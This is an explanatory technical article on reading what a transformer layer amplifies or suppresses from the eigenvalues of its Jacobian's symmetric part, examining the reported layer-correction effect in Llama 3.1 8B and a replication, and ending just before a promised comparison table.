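# Reading what a network layer amplifies or suppresses from the eigenvectors of its Jacobian

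## What a layer adds to its input and what its Jacobian measures

The Jacobian of a neural network layer is a matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, use this matrix to find directions in a network's internal state that a layer strengthens, weakens or leaves alone. They extract these directions in several ways, which can give different answers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) average the Jacobian with its transpose (the matrix flipped about its diagonal) and take the eigenvectors of the result. They use this method to argue that layers in many large language models undo part of what the previous layer added. The paper revises one that Patrawala and colleagues presented at the machine learning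 conference NeurIPS in 2025. Other researchers use the eigenvectors of the Jacobian itself, or its singular vectors.

### The residual stream and a layer's contribution

A transformer language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which Patrawala and colleagues report most of their results, each vector has 4,096 entries. A stack of layers (32 in this model) then modifies the vector at each token position, and a last step converts it into scores for the next token.

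A layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds the update to that vector. The running vector at each position is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Information in it therefore persists until a later layer removes it, which the layer can do only by adding its negative. The paper also points out that the stream has no privileged axes, because rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior the same. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a layer does to directions than what it does to individual entries.

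Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward sublayer) works on each position separately. If x is the residual stream at one position as it enters the layer, the two sublayers act in sequence:

x′ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

The layer's *contribution* is the sum of what the two sublayers add:

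f(x) = Attn(x) + MLP(x + Attn(x)), so that x_next = x + f(x).

The skip connection carries the input, the standalone x on the right, unchanged to the next layer. The layer's contribution, f(x), excludes this term. Attention also depends on the vectors at other positions, but below we hold those vectors fixed and vary only x.

The function f is far from linear. Attention weights positions by a nonlinear formula, the MLP passes its intermediate values through a nonlinear function, and most current models normalize the input to each sublayer. RMSNorm, the common form, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight.

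A *perturbation* Δ is a vector that an experimenter adds to x before the layer runs. Patrawala and colleagues, for example, add a multiple of the previous layer's contribution, which scales that contribution up or down, and observe how the next layer's output changes.

### The Jacobian, with and without the skip connection

For a small perturbation, calculus supplies a linear description of the layer near x:

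f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + JΔ

The matrix J is the Jacobian of f at x. The number in row j and column k is the rate at which entry j of the contribution changes as entry k of the input changes. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, J has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. J is specific to one layer, one token and one context. A different sentence gives a different x and therefore a different J.

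The "Jacobian lens", a phrase that has become common in 2026, differs from the Jacobian of a single layer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) starts from the same fact, that a Jacobian describes how a small change in a function's input affects its output. But the lens, as *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines it, is averaged over many passages of text and runs from one layer to a later target layer, so it can span several layers.

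Even for a single layer, there are two Jacobians in use. The matrix J above covers only the contribution, and the name for it here is the *update Jacobian*. The perturbation itself also travels along the skip connection, so the residual stream after the layer changes by

Δ + JΔ = (I + J)Δ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The sum I + J is the *block Jacobian*. Patrawala and colleagues work with the update Jacobian. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, use the letter J for the block Jacobian and write R for the update Jacobian, so the same letter means different things in the two papers.

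The difference affects how to interpret eigenvalues. An *eigenvector* of a matrix J is a nonzero vector v that J maps to a multiple of itself, and the *eigenvalue* λ is the factor, so Jv = λv. Adding the identity to J keeps every eigenvector and raises every eigenvalue by one.

| Eigenvalue of J | Eigenvalue of I + J | What remains of a perturbation along the eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | Nothing: the contribution cancels it |
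| 0 | 1 | The same perturbation |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | One and a half times the perturbation |

The line between suppressing and amplifying is therefore at 0 for eigenvalues of J and at 1 for eigenvalues of I + J. The two conventions can still classify the same direction differently. If J has an eigenvalue of −3, the corresponding eigenvalue of I + J is −2, so a perturbation along that eigenvector leaves the layer twice as large and reversed. Judged by the sign of J's eigenvalue, this direction is suppressed, but Fernando and Guitchounts, who count eigenvalues of I + J with magnitude above 1, would class it as expanding.

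The identity can also hide what the layer has learned. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the block Jacobians of late layers in Llama 3.1 8B are fairly close to symmetric, a property defined below. Most of the symmetry disappeared when they subtracted the identity, so it came from the skip connection, whose relative weight grows toward the end of the network, rather than from the attention and MLP sublayers.

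### A case where every reading agrees

Suppose the residual stream had only three entries, and a layer had the update Jacobian

J = diag(−1, 0.5, 0),

a matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Add the perturbation Δ = (2, 2, 2) to the input. The contribution changes by JΔ = (−2, 1, 0), and the residual stream after the layer changes by Δ + JΔ = (0, 3, 2). The layer erases the part of the perturbation along the first axis. It enlarges the part along the second by half and passes the third through unchanged. The three axes are the eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues −1, 0.5 and 0 tell the whole story.

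*Singular vectors* give another description of a matrix. Every real matrix has a set of input directions v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another, and a set of output directions u₁, u₂, …, also at right angles to one another, such that

Jvₖ = σₖuₖ.

All of these vectors have length one. The numbers σₖ, the *singular values*, are never negative, and the largest is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For the diagonal example, the singular values are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the input directions are again the three axes. The minus sign now appears in the output direction u₁, which points opposite to v₁.

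Unlike eigenvalues, the singular values of I + J can't be found by adding one to those of J. In the example, they are 1, 0.5 and 0 for J, but 0, 1.5 and 1 for I + J. The contribution responds most in the direction that the layer removes from the stream entirely, so anyone who reports singular values has to say which matrix they belong to.

Eigenvectors and singular vectors agree here because J is *symmetric* (J = Jᵀ). By the *spectral theorem*, every real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. It can therefore be written as QVQᵀ, where the columns of Q are eigenvectors of length one and V is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. This makes every symmetric matrix diagonal when seen from a rotated set of axes, so whatever holds for the example with three entries also holds for a symmetric Jacobian with 4,096. Any perturbation splits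 into components along the eigenvectors, and J multiplies each component by the corresponding eigenvalue.

### Why a real Jacobian is not symmetric

The structure of an MLP shows why a symmetric Jacobian would be surprising. An MLP consists of many channels, also called neurons. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) describes each channel by a reader u, the input direction it responds to, and a writer v, the direction it adds to the residual stream. The Jacobian of the MLP is the sum of the products vuᵀ over all channels, so transposing it swaps every reader with its writer. A single channel gives a symmetric matrix only if its reader and writer lie along the same line, and there is no reason to expect this of a channel that detects one thing in order to write another.

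An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders* (2015) shows that tying an autoencoder's weights, which means making the output weights the transpose of the input weights, is enough to make its Jacobian symmetric. A symmetric Jacobian has only real eigenvalues. Transformers learn the two sets of weights separately, but *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) reports the effect of tying them in a trained model, Qwen3-0.6B. Before the change, 88.5% of the eigenvalues of its feed-forward Jacobians had sizable imaginary parts, and afterward none did.

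Any square matrix J is the sum of a *symmetric part*, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an *antisymmetric part*, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2. Patrawala and colleagues use the eigenvectors of S. A sends every vector to one at right angles to it, or to zero. The skip connection adds the identity, which is symmetric, so the block Jacobian has symmetric part I + S and the same antisymmetric part A. Oskin (2026) found in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that the directions representing concepts in a 12-layer model turn together from one layer to the next, and traced this turn to the antisymmetric part of the layer's linear response. Oh and colleagues found that the Jacobians of trained MLPs were more symmetric than any they obtained by shuffling the pairing of writers and readers, while those of untrained MLPs were not.

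If a matrix isn't symmetric, the guarantees of the spectral theorem can fail, some while others still hold. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) turns every vector in the plane by 90 degrees. No nonzero real vector stays on its own line, so the matrix has no real eigenvectors. Its eigenvalues are i and −i. In general, when a real matrix has a pair of complex eigenvalues a ± bi, there is a plane in which it turns vectors as well as scaling them.

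The matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (0, 0.5) has real eigenvalues, −1 and 0.5, but its eigenvectors (1, 0) and (2, 1) are only about 27 degrees apart. This is because the entry 3 makes a change along the second axis of the input produce a large response along the first axis. A perturbation therefore no longer splits into independent pieces at right angles, and the amount that belongs to each eigenvector is no longer the ordinary projection onto it. The three descriptions also give different values because they measure different properties of the matrix. The eigenvalues of the symmetric part are about −1.93 and 1.43, and the singular values are about 3.20 and 0.16.

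*Normality* separates these two cases. A matrix is normal if it commutes with its transpose, JJᵀ = JᵀJ. Equivalently, it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other, which may have complex entries. Symmetric matrices and rotations are normal, including the 90-degree turn above, but the matrix with the entry 3 is not.

RMSNorm alone gives a reason to expect that the Jacobians of trained sublayers are not normal either. Doubling x does not change the normalized vector that the sublayer receives (apart from the effect of a tiny constant added for numerical stability). Patrawala and colleagues call this layernorm blindness. The sublayer therefore does not respond to a small perturbation along x, so Jx = 0. If J were normal, Jᵀx would have the same length as Jx, so it would also be zero. Then no small perturbation could change how much the sublayer writes along x, a restriction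 that neither the architecture nor the training imposes.

For a real layer, then, one has to choose what to decompose. For each eigenvector of the symmetric part S, the sign of the eigenvalue shows whether the layer's response to a perturbation in that direction points along the perturbation, against it or neither. The eigenvectors of the Jacobian itself identify the lines and planes that the Jacobian maps into themselves. Its eigenvalues are complex where it turns vectors within a plane. The Jacobian's singular vectors pair input directions with the output directions they produce, and its singular values rank these pairs by the strength of the response.

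## The case for reading the signs of the symmetric part's eigenvalues

A layer can respond to a perturbation in any of 4,096 dimensions. Patrawala and colleagues begin their argument for the symmetric part S with a definition that reduces this response to a single sign. They take the cosine similarity between the perturbation Δ and the change it causes in the layer's contribution, f(x + Δ) − f(x). Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. If it is negative, they call the perturbation *corrected*, meaning that the layer's response points at least partly against it.

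The definition concerns how the contribution changes rather than the direction of the contribution itself. Two adjacent layers could write opposing vectors only because both react to something an earlier layer wrote, and changing the first layer's contribution might then leave the second's unchanged. A shared reaction to an earlier layer can't explain a negative cosine between Δ and the change in the second layer's contribution, because the experimenter varies only the input to the second layer.

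### From a cosine to a weighted sum

Lengths are positive, so the cosine has the same sign as the dot product. The layer corrects Δ exactly when

(f(x + Δ) − f(x)) · Δ < 0.

For a small perturbation, the change in the contribution is approximately JΔ, and the condition becomes

ΔᵀJΔ < 0.

(If this product is exactly zero, the higher-order terms that the linear description neglects decide the sign.)

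The next step brings in the symmetric part. The product ΔᵀJΔ is a single number, and transposing a number leaves it unchanged, so ΔᵀJΔ = ΔᵀJᵀΔ. Averaging the two expressions gives

ΔᵀJΔ = ½Δᵀ(J + Jᵀ)Δ = ΔᵀSΔ.

This step is exact because AΔ is always perpendicular to Δ, so the antisymmetric part A adds nothing to the dot product with Δ. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (0, 0.5) has a symmetric part with rows (−1, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). The full matrix maps Δ = (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), and the symmetric part maps it to (0.5, 2). Both results have a dot product of 2.5 with Δ.

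By the spectral theorem, S = QVQᵀ, with the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … on the diagonal of V. The vector q = QᵀΔ lists the components of Δ along the eigenvectors. Substituting gives

ΔᵀSΔ = qᵀVq = λ₁q₁² + λ₂q₂² + …

The layer therefore corrects a small perturbation if and only if the sum of λᵢqᵢ² is negative.

The squares qᵢ² add up to the squared length of Δ. Dividing the sum by that squared length gives a weighted average of the eigenvalues, known as the *Rayleigh quotient*:

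r(Δ) = (λ₁q₁² + λ₂q₂² + …) / (q₁² + q₂² + …).

The weight of each eigenvalue is the share of the perturbation's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. In response to a small perturbation Δ, the layer adds the quotient r(Δ) times Δ to the residual stream, plus a component at right angles to Δ.

### Corrected, reinforced and untouched

Patrawala and colleagues claim that the eigenvectors of S with negative eigenvalues span the corrected subspace, and that each eigenvalue gives the strength of the correction. They take a positive eigenvalue to mean that the layer reinforces the corresponding direction in proportion to the eigenvalue, and they describe directions with eigenvalues near zero as mostly untouched.

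They motivate the scale with a perturbation Δ that is an eigenvector of J itself, with eigenvalue λ. After the layer, (1 + λ)Δ remains in the residual stream. At λ = −1 the layer cancels the perturbation completely, which is why they read −1 as a full reversal.

For an eigenvector v of S, the scale applies only to the part of the response along v. Splitting J into its symmetric and antisymmetric parts gives

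Jv = λv + Av,

and Av is at right angles to v. An eigenvalue of −1 thus guarantees that the layer cancels v itself, though Av may add something elsewhere. An eigenvalue of zero guarantees that the layer neither strengthens nor weakens v, though it may still respond to it.

Within these limits, the case for S is strong. S is the only symmetric matrix for which ΔᵀSΔ = ΔᵀJΔ for every Δ. Under the definition of correction, its eigenvectors give an orthogonal set of directions in which the layer's corrections and reinforcements simply add up. The eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue is the direction the layer opposes most strongly, in the sense that r(Δ) is lowest there. The eigenvector with the next-lowest eigenvalue is the most strongly opposed direction orthogonal to the first, and so on up to the most strongly reinforced direction.

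The word "subspace" in the claim is also justified, because the layer corrects any perturbation that is a mixture of eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. For such a mixture, every term in the weighted sum is negative or zero, and at least one is negative. The eigenvectors of J itself don't guarantee this, because they need not be at right angles to one another.

The number of negative eigenvalues is the dimension of the largest subspace in which the layer corrects every perturbation. Any larger subspace would contain a vector built only from the remaining eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are zero or positive, and the layer doesn't correct such a vector. The largest subspace isn't unique, because the layer still corrects every perturbation in it if we tilt it slightly.

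### How to compute the directions

The experimenter first runs the model normally on a text and, at one token, records the vector x that enters the layer and the previous layer's contribution, a. Automatic differentiation then computes J by applying the chain rule to each operation in the program, so the derivatives are exact up to rounding error. One backward pass through the layer gives one row of J, the derivatives of one output entry with respect to all the input entries. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B therefore needs 4,096 passes, although software can run many of them together.

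Differentiating the layer's whole output gives I + J, so the experimenter must subtract the identity to exclude the skip connection. This step is easy to miss because Patrawala and colleagues use "Layer" for the whole output in one place and for the contribution alone in another. Without the subtraction, a direction that the layer fully cancels would have an eigenvalue of 0 and look as if the layer left it unchanged.

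The remaining steps are short:

1. Average J with its transpose to get S.
2. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of S with a routine for symmetric matrices.
3. Compute q = Qᵀa, the components of the previous layer's contribution along the eigenvectors.
4. Sort the eigenvectors by qᵢ² and inspect the eigenvalues of those at the top of the list.

Patrawala and colleagues plot the distribution of eigenvalues for the fifty eigenvectors with the largest qᵢ². S describes how the layer would respond to any perturbation, including many that the previous layer never produces. Selecting directions by their share of a limits the plot to those that the previous layer used at this token.

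Fernando and Guitchounts compute Jacobians of the same size in a different setting. They pass the vector at the last token of each text through an isolated copy of the layer, as if that token were the only one in the context. The attention weight on that single position is always 1. A perturbation can still change what the token passes to itself through attention, but not how much the token draws on earlier tokens. They also average 1,000 such Jacobians for each layer before computing eigenvalues.

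An averaged Jacobian suits a survey of what a layer does in general. It is less suited to studying correction, because Patrawala and colleagues conjecture that a layer uses the surrounding context to determine what to remove. They preserve that context by defining the response so that, with no perturbation, it equals the layer's actual contribution at the token. Also, although the symmetric part of an averaged Jacobian is the average of the symmetric parts, its eigenvectors need not be eigenvectors for any single token. A direction that a layer erases in one context and doubles in another would average out to neutral.

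### A perturbation that lies mostly on a corrected direction

The proof that Patrawala and colleagues give ends with a looser statement than the algebra supports. They conclude that if a perturbation "decomposes heavily" onto an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, the layer corrects it. But the sign depends on the whole weighted sum, and a small share of the perturbation can outweigh a large one if its eigenvalue is bigger. Consider a perturbation of length one with components along two eigenvectors:

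| Eigenvector | Share of squared length | Eigenvalue | Share × eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.81 | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| v₂ | 0.19 | +1 | +0.190 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | +0.109 |

The perturbation is only about 26 degrees from v₁, a corrected direction. The sum is still positive, so by the paper's definition the layer reinforces the perturbation.

We can replace "heavily" with an exact condition. Let w be the share of the perturbation along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue λ, and let λ_max be the largest eigenvalue of S, assumed positive. In the worst case, the rest of the perturbation lies entirely along the eigenvector of λ_max. The layer is certain to correct the perturbation if

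w > λ_max / (λ_max + |λ|).

With eigenvalues of −0.1 and 1, as in the table, w must exceed 91%, but with −1 and 0.5 it must exceed only a third. How much of a perturbation must lie along a corrected direction therefore depends on how that direction's eigenvalue compares with the layer's largest positive eigenvalue.

The gap matters for inferences about the previous layer's contribution as a whole. The fifty directions that Patrawala and colleagues select account for somewhat more than 15% of the squared length of a. Suppose they held exactly 15% and all fifty had an eigenvalue of −1. They would add −0.15 to the weighted average, and the other 85% could cancel this with an average eigenvalue of only about +0.18. The eigenvalues of the largest components therefore can't establish whether the layer corrects a overall. It is simpler to compute aᵀJa directly, which takes one Jacobian-vector product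 and no eigenvectors.

The counterexample is a weaker objection to reading individual directions. If J is symmetric in the example above, neither eigenvector has an off-axis response. The perturbation enters the layer with components of about 0.90 and 0.44 and leaves with 0.81 and 0.87. The layer has weakened the first component by a tenth and doubled the second, as expected from the two eigenvalues.

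The single number for the whole perturbation, aᵀJa, can hide opposing effects. If half of the perturbation's squared length lay along eigenvectors with eigenvalue −1 and half along eigenvectors with eigenvalue +1, the sum would be zero. Judging by the overall cosine, the layer would seem to have left the perturbation alone, when it had erased one component and doubled the other. Only the decomposition shows both effects, which is the best reason to compute eigenvectors rather than stop at aᵀJa.

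### Reactivity in ecology and neuroscience

Ecologists have used the eigenvalues of a symmetric part in much the same way since 1997, when Neubert and Caswell introduced a measure called *reactivity*. An ecosystem at a stable equilibrium returns to it after any small disturbance, but may first move further away. Reactivity is the fastest rate, over all possible disturbances, at which the distance from equilibrium can initially grow.

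Verdy and Caswell (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of reactive ecological dynamics*, set out the derivation. Let z be the deviation from equilibrium and M the Jacobian there, so that dz/dt = Mz. The relative growth rate of the length of z is

zᵀMz / zᵀz = zᵀ(M + Mᵀ)z / 2zᵀz.

This is the Rayleigh quotient of the symmetric part of M. Its maximum over all z is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, so this eigenvalue is the reactivity.

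Broda, Haslam-Hyde and Zeeman (2025), in *A Radial and Tangential Framework for Studying Transient Reactivity*, give an example in two variables:

dx/dt = −x − 8y

dy/dt = −3y

The matrix of this system has eigenvalues −1 and −3, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But its symmetric part has rows (−1, −4) and (−4, −3), with eigenvalues of about 2.12 and −6.12. A disturbance along the eigenvector for the positive eigenvalue initially grows at a rate of about 2.12 per unit of time, and some disturbances reach about 1.67 times their original size before they decay. If the same matrix were the update Jacobian of a layer, the layer would reinforce some perturbations even though both of the matrix's eigenvalues are negative.

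Broda and colleagues also split the motion of a disturbance into a radial part, toward or away from the equilibrium, and a tangential part at right angles to it. Patrawala and colleagues use the sign of the radial rate, and the tangential part corresponds to the off-axis response. In two dimensions, the radial rate follows a sine wave as the direction of the disturbance turns, and its highest and lowest values are the two eigenvalues of the symmetric part. The lowest value, which marks a layer's most strongly corrected direction, is called *attenuation*, which Townley and Hodgson introduced as the counterpart of reactivity.

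Other fields use the same quantity. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) gives "numerical abscissa" as another name for reactivity. *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) applies it to neural circuits, alongside the largest real part of the ordinary eigenvalues, which determines whether disturbances eventually die out.

Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, used the symmetric part to sort networks into two classes. They studied linear networks in which each unit's activity decays on its own and each unit receives input from the others through a connectivity matrix. In one class, the response to every brief input only decays, while in the other, the response to some brief inputs grows before it decays. A stable network belongs to the second class if and only if the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of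 its connectivity matrix exceeds 1. The threshold is 1 rather than 0 because input from other units has to offset the decay before activity can grow.

For large networks with random connections, they could calculate the boundary between the classes. If the variance of each connection is g²/N, where N is the number of units, the eigenvalues of the connectivity matrix fill a disk of radius g, and the eigenvalues of its symmetric part reach √2g. At g = 0.5 the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is about 0.71, and the network amplifies nothing. At g = 0.9 it is about 1.27, so the network amplifies some inputs although it is still stable. The connectivity matrix is non-normal in both cases, so non-normality alone does not produce amplification.

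These precedents support treating the sign of the response along a perturbation as meaningful and the extreme eigenvalues as the limits of that response. They give less support to reading all 4,096 eigenvectors as a catalog of what a layer does. Bondanelli and Ostojic used the symmetric part to determine whether a network amplifies anything. They used the singular vectors of a different matrix, the one that maps the network's initial state to its state after a given time, to find which inputs it had amplified by then and into which patterns of activity.

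The analogy with a transformer layer holds best when the layer's update is small. The formula x_next = x + f(x) then resembles a short step of a system that changes continuously at rate f(x), and a perturbation counts as corrected if it starts to shrink. In one respect, a measure of the immediate response suits a transformer better than it suits an ecosystem. The same matrix M governs an ecosystem near equilibrium for as long as a disturbance lasts, so its ordinary eigenvalues eventually determine whether the disturbance grows or shrinks. A standard transformer applies each layer once, and the next layer has a different Jacobian, so no single J acts long enough for this to happen. However, a layer takes its whole step at once, and for systems that move in whole steps, Verdy and Caswell compute reactivity from the largest singular value instead.

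Ecologists also have to decide how to measure the size of a disturbance. Verdy and Caswell note that one may want to count biomass rather than individuals, for example, and they show how to recompute reactivity with a different weight for each variable. The choice of weights can change whether any disturbance grows at first. If the second variable in the example of Broda and colleagues counts four times as much, the −8 in the matrix becomes −2. The ordinary eigenvalues are still −1 and −3, but those of the symmetric part become about −0.59 and −3.41, so no disturbance grows even briefly.

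Which directions a layer corrects or reinforces depends on the choice of inner product. Patrawala and colleagues use the ordinary dot product on the residual stream. Rotating the stream doesn't change their classification, because rotations preserve dot products, but stretching some axes more than others could. One reason to prefer the ordinary dot product is that RMSNorm normalizes each vector by its Euclidean length. But RMSNorm also applies learned weights, so two perturbations of equal length in the stream can have very different sizes when they reach the computation inside a sublayer.

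## What the method found in Llama 3.1 8B

Patrawala and colleagues devised the eigenvalue reading to explain why layers tend to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. They computed the cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of layers at the same token, and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The average was about −0.2 for adjacent layers and mostly near zero or positive for layers further apart. They call this partial reversal the *Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism* (TLCM). Many interpretability researchers assume instead that layers build on one another by adding new information or reinforcing what is already there, in which case the similarity should usually be zero or more.

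### How strongly adjacent layers oppose each other

The opposition is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. Average similarities for adjacent layers typically lie between −0.3 and −0.15, and the lowest are near −0.4. Across individual tokens and layers, the distribution of similarities has a large peak near −0.2 and a small one near +0.1, with a dip around −0.1. Patrawala and colleagues therefore count any similarity of −0.1 or lower as a TLCM activation.

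They compared this cutoff with two chance baselines. The first treats both contributions as random vectors with independent normal entries. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two such vectors has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so the cutoff is more than six standard deviations below the mean. But real contributions vary more in some directions than in others, and in the layers where TLCM is most active, 500 to 800 dimensions hold 80% of their variance. The second baseline preserves this unevenness by pairing one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's contribution at a different token. These similarities have a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cutoff is about three standard deviations below the mean.

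Both models treat adjacent layers as independent, although each layer reads a residual stream that contains the previous layer's contribution. The comparison rules out coincidence but does not identify the cause. A similarity that is unlikely to arise by chance can also be small. At a cosine similarity of −0.2, only 4% of the squared length of the second contribution lies along the first.

A search in early December 2026 found one independent replication and no public reviews. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) ran Patrawala and colleagues' released code on about a million tokens and found a weaker effect. Across the sixteen adjacent pairs in the part of the network where TLCM is most active, the average was −0.123 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.133 for the base version. The strongest single pairs reached −0.21 and −0.23, so the published figure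 of −0.2 is closer to the strongest pairs than to the average. Across all 31 adjacent pairs, the averages were only −0.025 and −0.034. The fifteen pairs outside the active part must therefore average about +0.08 and +0.07, so the layers in those pairs tend to reinforce each other.

Patrawala and colleagues found that MLP contributions oppose both the preceding attention contribution and the previous layer's MLP contribution. Attention contributions tend to align with one another, but they also oppose the MLP contributions of earlier layers. The MLPs therefore seem to make most of the corrections.

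The number of TLCM activations also differs between tokens. When the researchers counted them at each token as Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 prompts, line breaks averaged about 12 and the word "sustainability" fewer than 8. The 2025 abstract by Patrawala and colleagues described the effect as strongest on punctuation and numbers. The 2026 version uses the phrase "contextually dependent tokens", which is an interpretation of the same kind of result. In long WikiText documents, the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text, which gives that interpretation some support.

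The token counts provide less evidence than they seem to. Several date words near the top of the list, such as "Jul" and "Today", occur exactly 100 times, with an identical count each time. This would happen if every prompt began with the same text, in which case the hundred observations of each word would amount to one.

### Which models show it, and when it appears in training

Patrawala and colleagues found TLCM in five of the seven open-weight model families they examined (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest that dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, may explain the absence, since both architectures include it after each sublayer.

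Dam and Gopalakrishnan found an average similarity of +0.083 in Phi-3-mini, but it fell to −0.047 when they subtracted each layer's mean contribution, a component that all tokens share. In Gemma-2B, the average is −0.015, but it drops to −0.121 without a single large entry of the residual stream that hides most of the opposition. GPT-2's average stays clearly positive under every such adjustment. Mistral-7B, from a family that counts as showing TLCM, averages only −0.026 before adjustment and −0.035 after. The strength of the effect therefore varies widely among the five families counted as showing it.

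Patrawala and colleagues considered RMSNorm as another architectural explanation for TLCM. RMSNorm removes information about the length of the residual vector, so a sublayer might write too much and the next layer might then trim the excess. They looked for TLCM in models that apply normalization in different places. Gemma 2 normalizes each sublayer's output as well as its input, and OLMo 2 normalizes the output instead of the input. Both still show TLCM, so the missing length information can't be the whole explanation.

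Models acquire TLCM during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent opposition between adjacent layers 5% of the way through training. By 21%, or about half a trillion tokens, adjacent layers in the middle of the network had begun to oppose each other, and the pattern then strengthened and spread. OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B followed the same course. This rules out fine-tuning as the origin and shows that the effect is not a passing instability of early training.

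But the timing varies widely between models. Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed the smaller OLMo-1B through fifteen checkpoints and found that the average turned negative between 33 and 64 billion tokens. In TinyLlama-1.1B, it turned negative between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, the average was still positive after 5.1 trillion tokens, although it had fallen from +0.193 to +0.031.

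### Scaling the previous layer's contribution

To rule out the possibility that both layers were responding to some earlier layer, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the previous layer's contribution, a, in the next layer's input. They added αa to that input, with α running from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so that it contained (1 + α)a instead of a. The contribution is absent at α = −1, unchanged at 0, and doubled at 1. For each value of α, they measured the cosine similarity between a and the next layer's contribution, b(α).

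The linear description of the layer predicts the outcome:

a · b(α) ≈ a · b(0) + α aᵀJa.

The slope of this line is aᵀJa, so a falling line means the layer corrects a. The cosine similarity also depends on the length of b(α), so it may not follow a straight line exactly.

Patrawala and colleagues sampled five tokens for each layer they plotted, and in these tokens the cosine fell nearly linearly as α rose. The next layer opposed the doubled contribution more than the original one, though the opposition started to weaken beyond α = 2. At α = −1, the cosine became positive in some layers, mostly early ones, so the next layer wrote in the direction of the missing contribution. They connect this with self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when a researcher disables an earlier part. They also caution that extreme values of α put the model in states it doesn't reach in normal use.

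Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the same reversal as an average over many tokens, after removing shared components and a few dominant entries. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer normally writes about −0.135 times the previous layer's contribution along that contribution's direction. When they removed the contribution from the next layer's input, that layer wrote about +0.14 times the contribution instead. This need not be a repair, because adjacent layers receive similar inputs and the second may write some of the same content whether or not the first has.

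The intervention shows that the next layer's output depends on a, but not that this dependence is specific to a. Patrawala and colleagues did not scale any other vector for comparison, and a layer that opposed every perturbation equally would produce the same falling line.

### The eigenvalues along the previous layer's contribution

The Jacobian experiment was meant to test whether the next layer weakens all of a or only parts of it. Patrawala and colleagues collected 50 cases with TLCM and 50 without it, each consisting of one token and two adjacent layers. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the released code takes all the cases from a single text. It selects cases with a cosine similarity between −0.3 and −0.1 for the first group and within 0.015 of zero for the second.

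For each case, the researchers picked the fifty eigenvectors of the second layer's S with the largest shares of a. They pooled the eigenvalues, 2,500 per group, into a histogram. With TLCM, the histogram has two peaks, a higher one near −1 (full cancellation) and another near +0.5 (reinforcement by half). Without TLCM, it has one strong peak at 0.

Patrawala and colleagues conclude that correction is selective. This is well supported as a description of how the layer treats different components of a. The eigenvalues have two peaks with opposite signs, which is hard to reconcile with uniform weakening. If the layer weakened a uniformly, it would remove the same fraction of every component, and the eigenvalues would cluster around one negative value.

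It covers only a small part of a, however, since the fifty directions hold just over 15% of its squared length. Even that share is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the directions with the largest shares. For a random vector with 4,096 independent normal components, the fifty largest squares hold about 10% of the total. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found the same 10% for random directions in the largest models they tested, where they used the Jacobian of the MLP alone. The previous contribution is therefore only about one and a half times as concentrated on its top fifty eigenvectors as a random direction is on its own top fifty.

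The histogram also counts every selected eigenvalue once, whether its eigenvector accounts for 2% of a or 0.2%. Its peaks show how many directions fall in each range, but not how much of a lies there. Measuring how much the layer amplifies or suppresses a as a whole requires the Rayleigh quotient r(a).

### The same test with other vectors

Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated the experiment on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with the same text and selection rules, and also computed the Rayleigh quotient. For comparison, they replaced a for each Jacobian, first with the same layer's contribution at another token and then with a random direction. The table gives the shares of the top fifty eigenvalues that were strongly negative or clearly positive, and the quotient for the whole vector.

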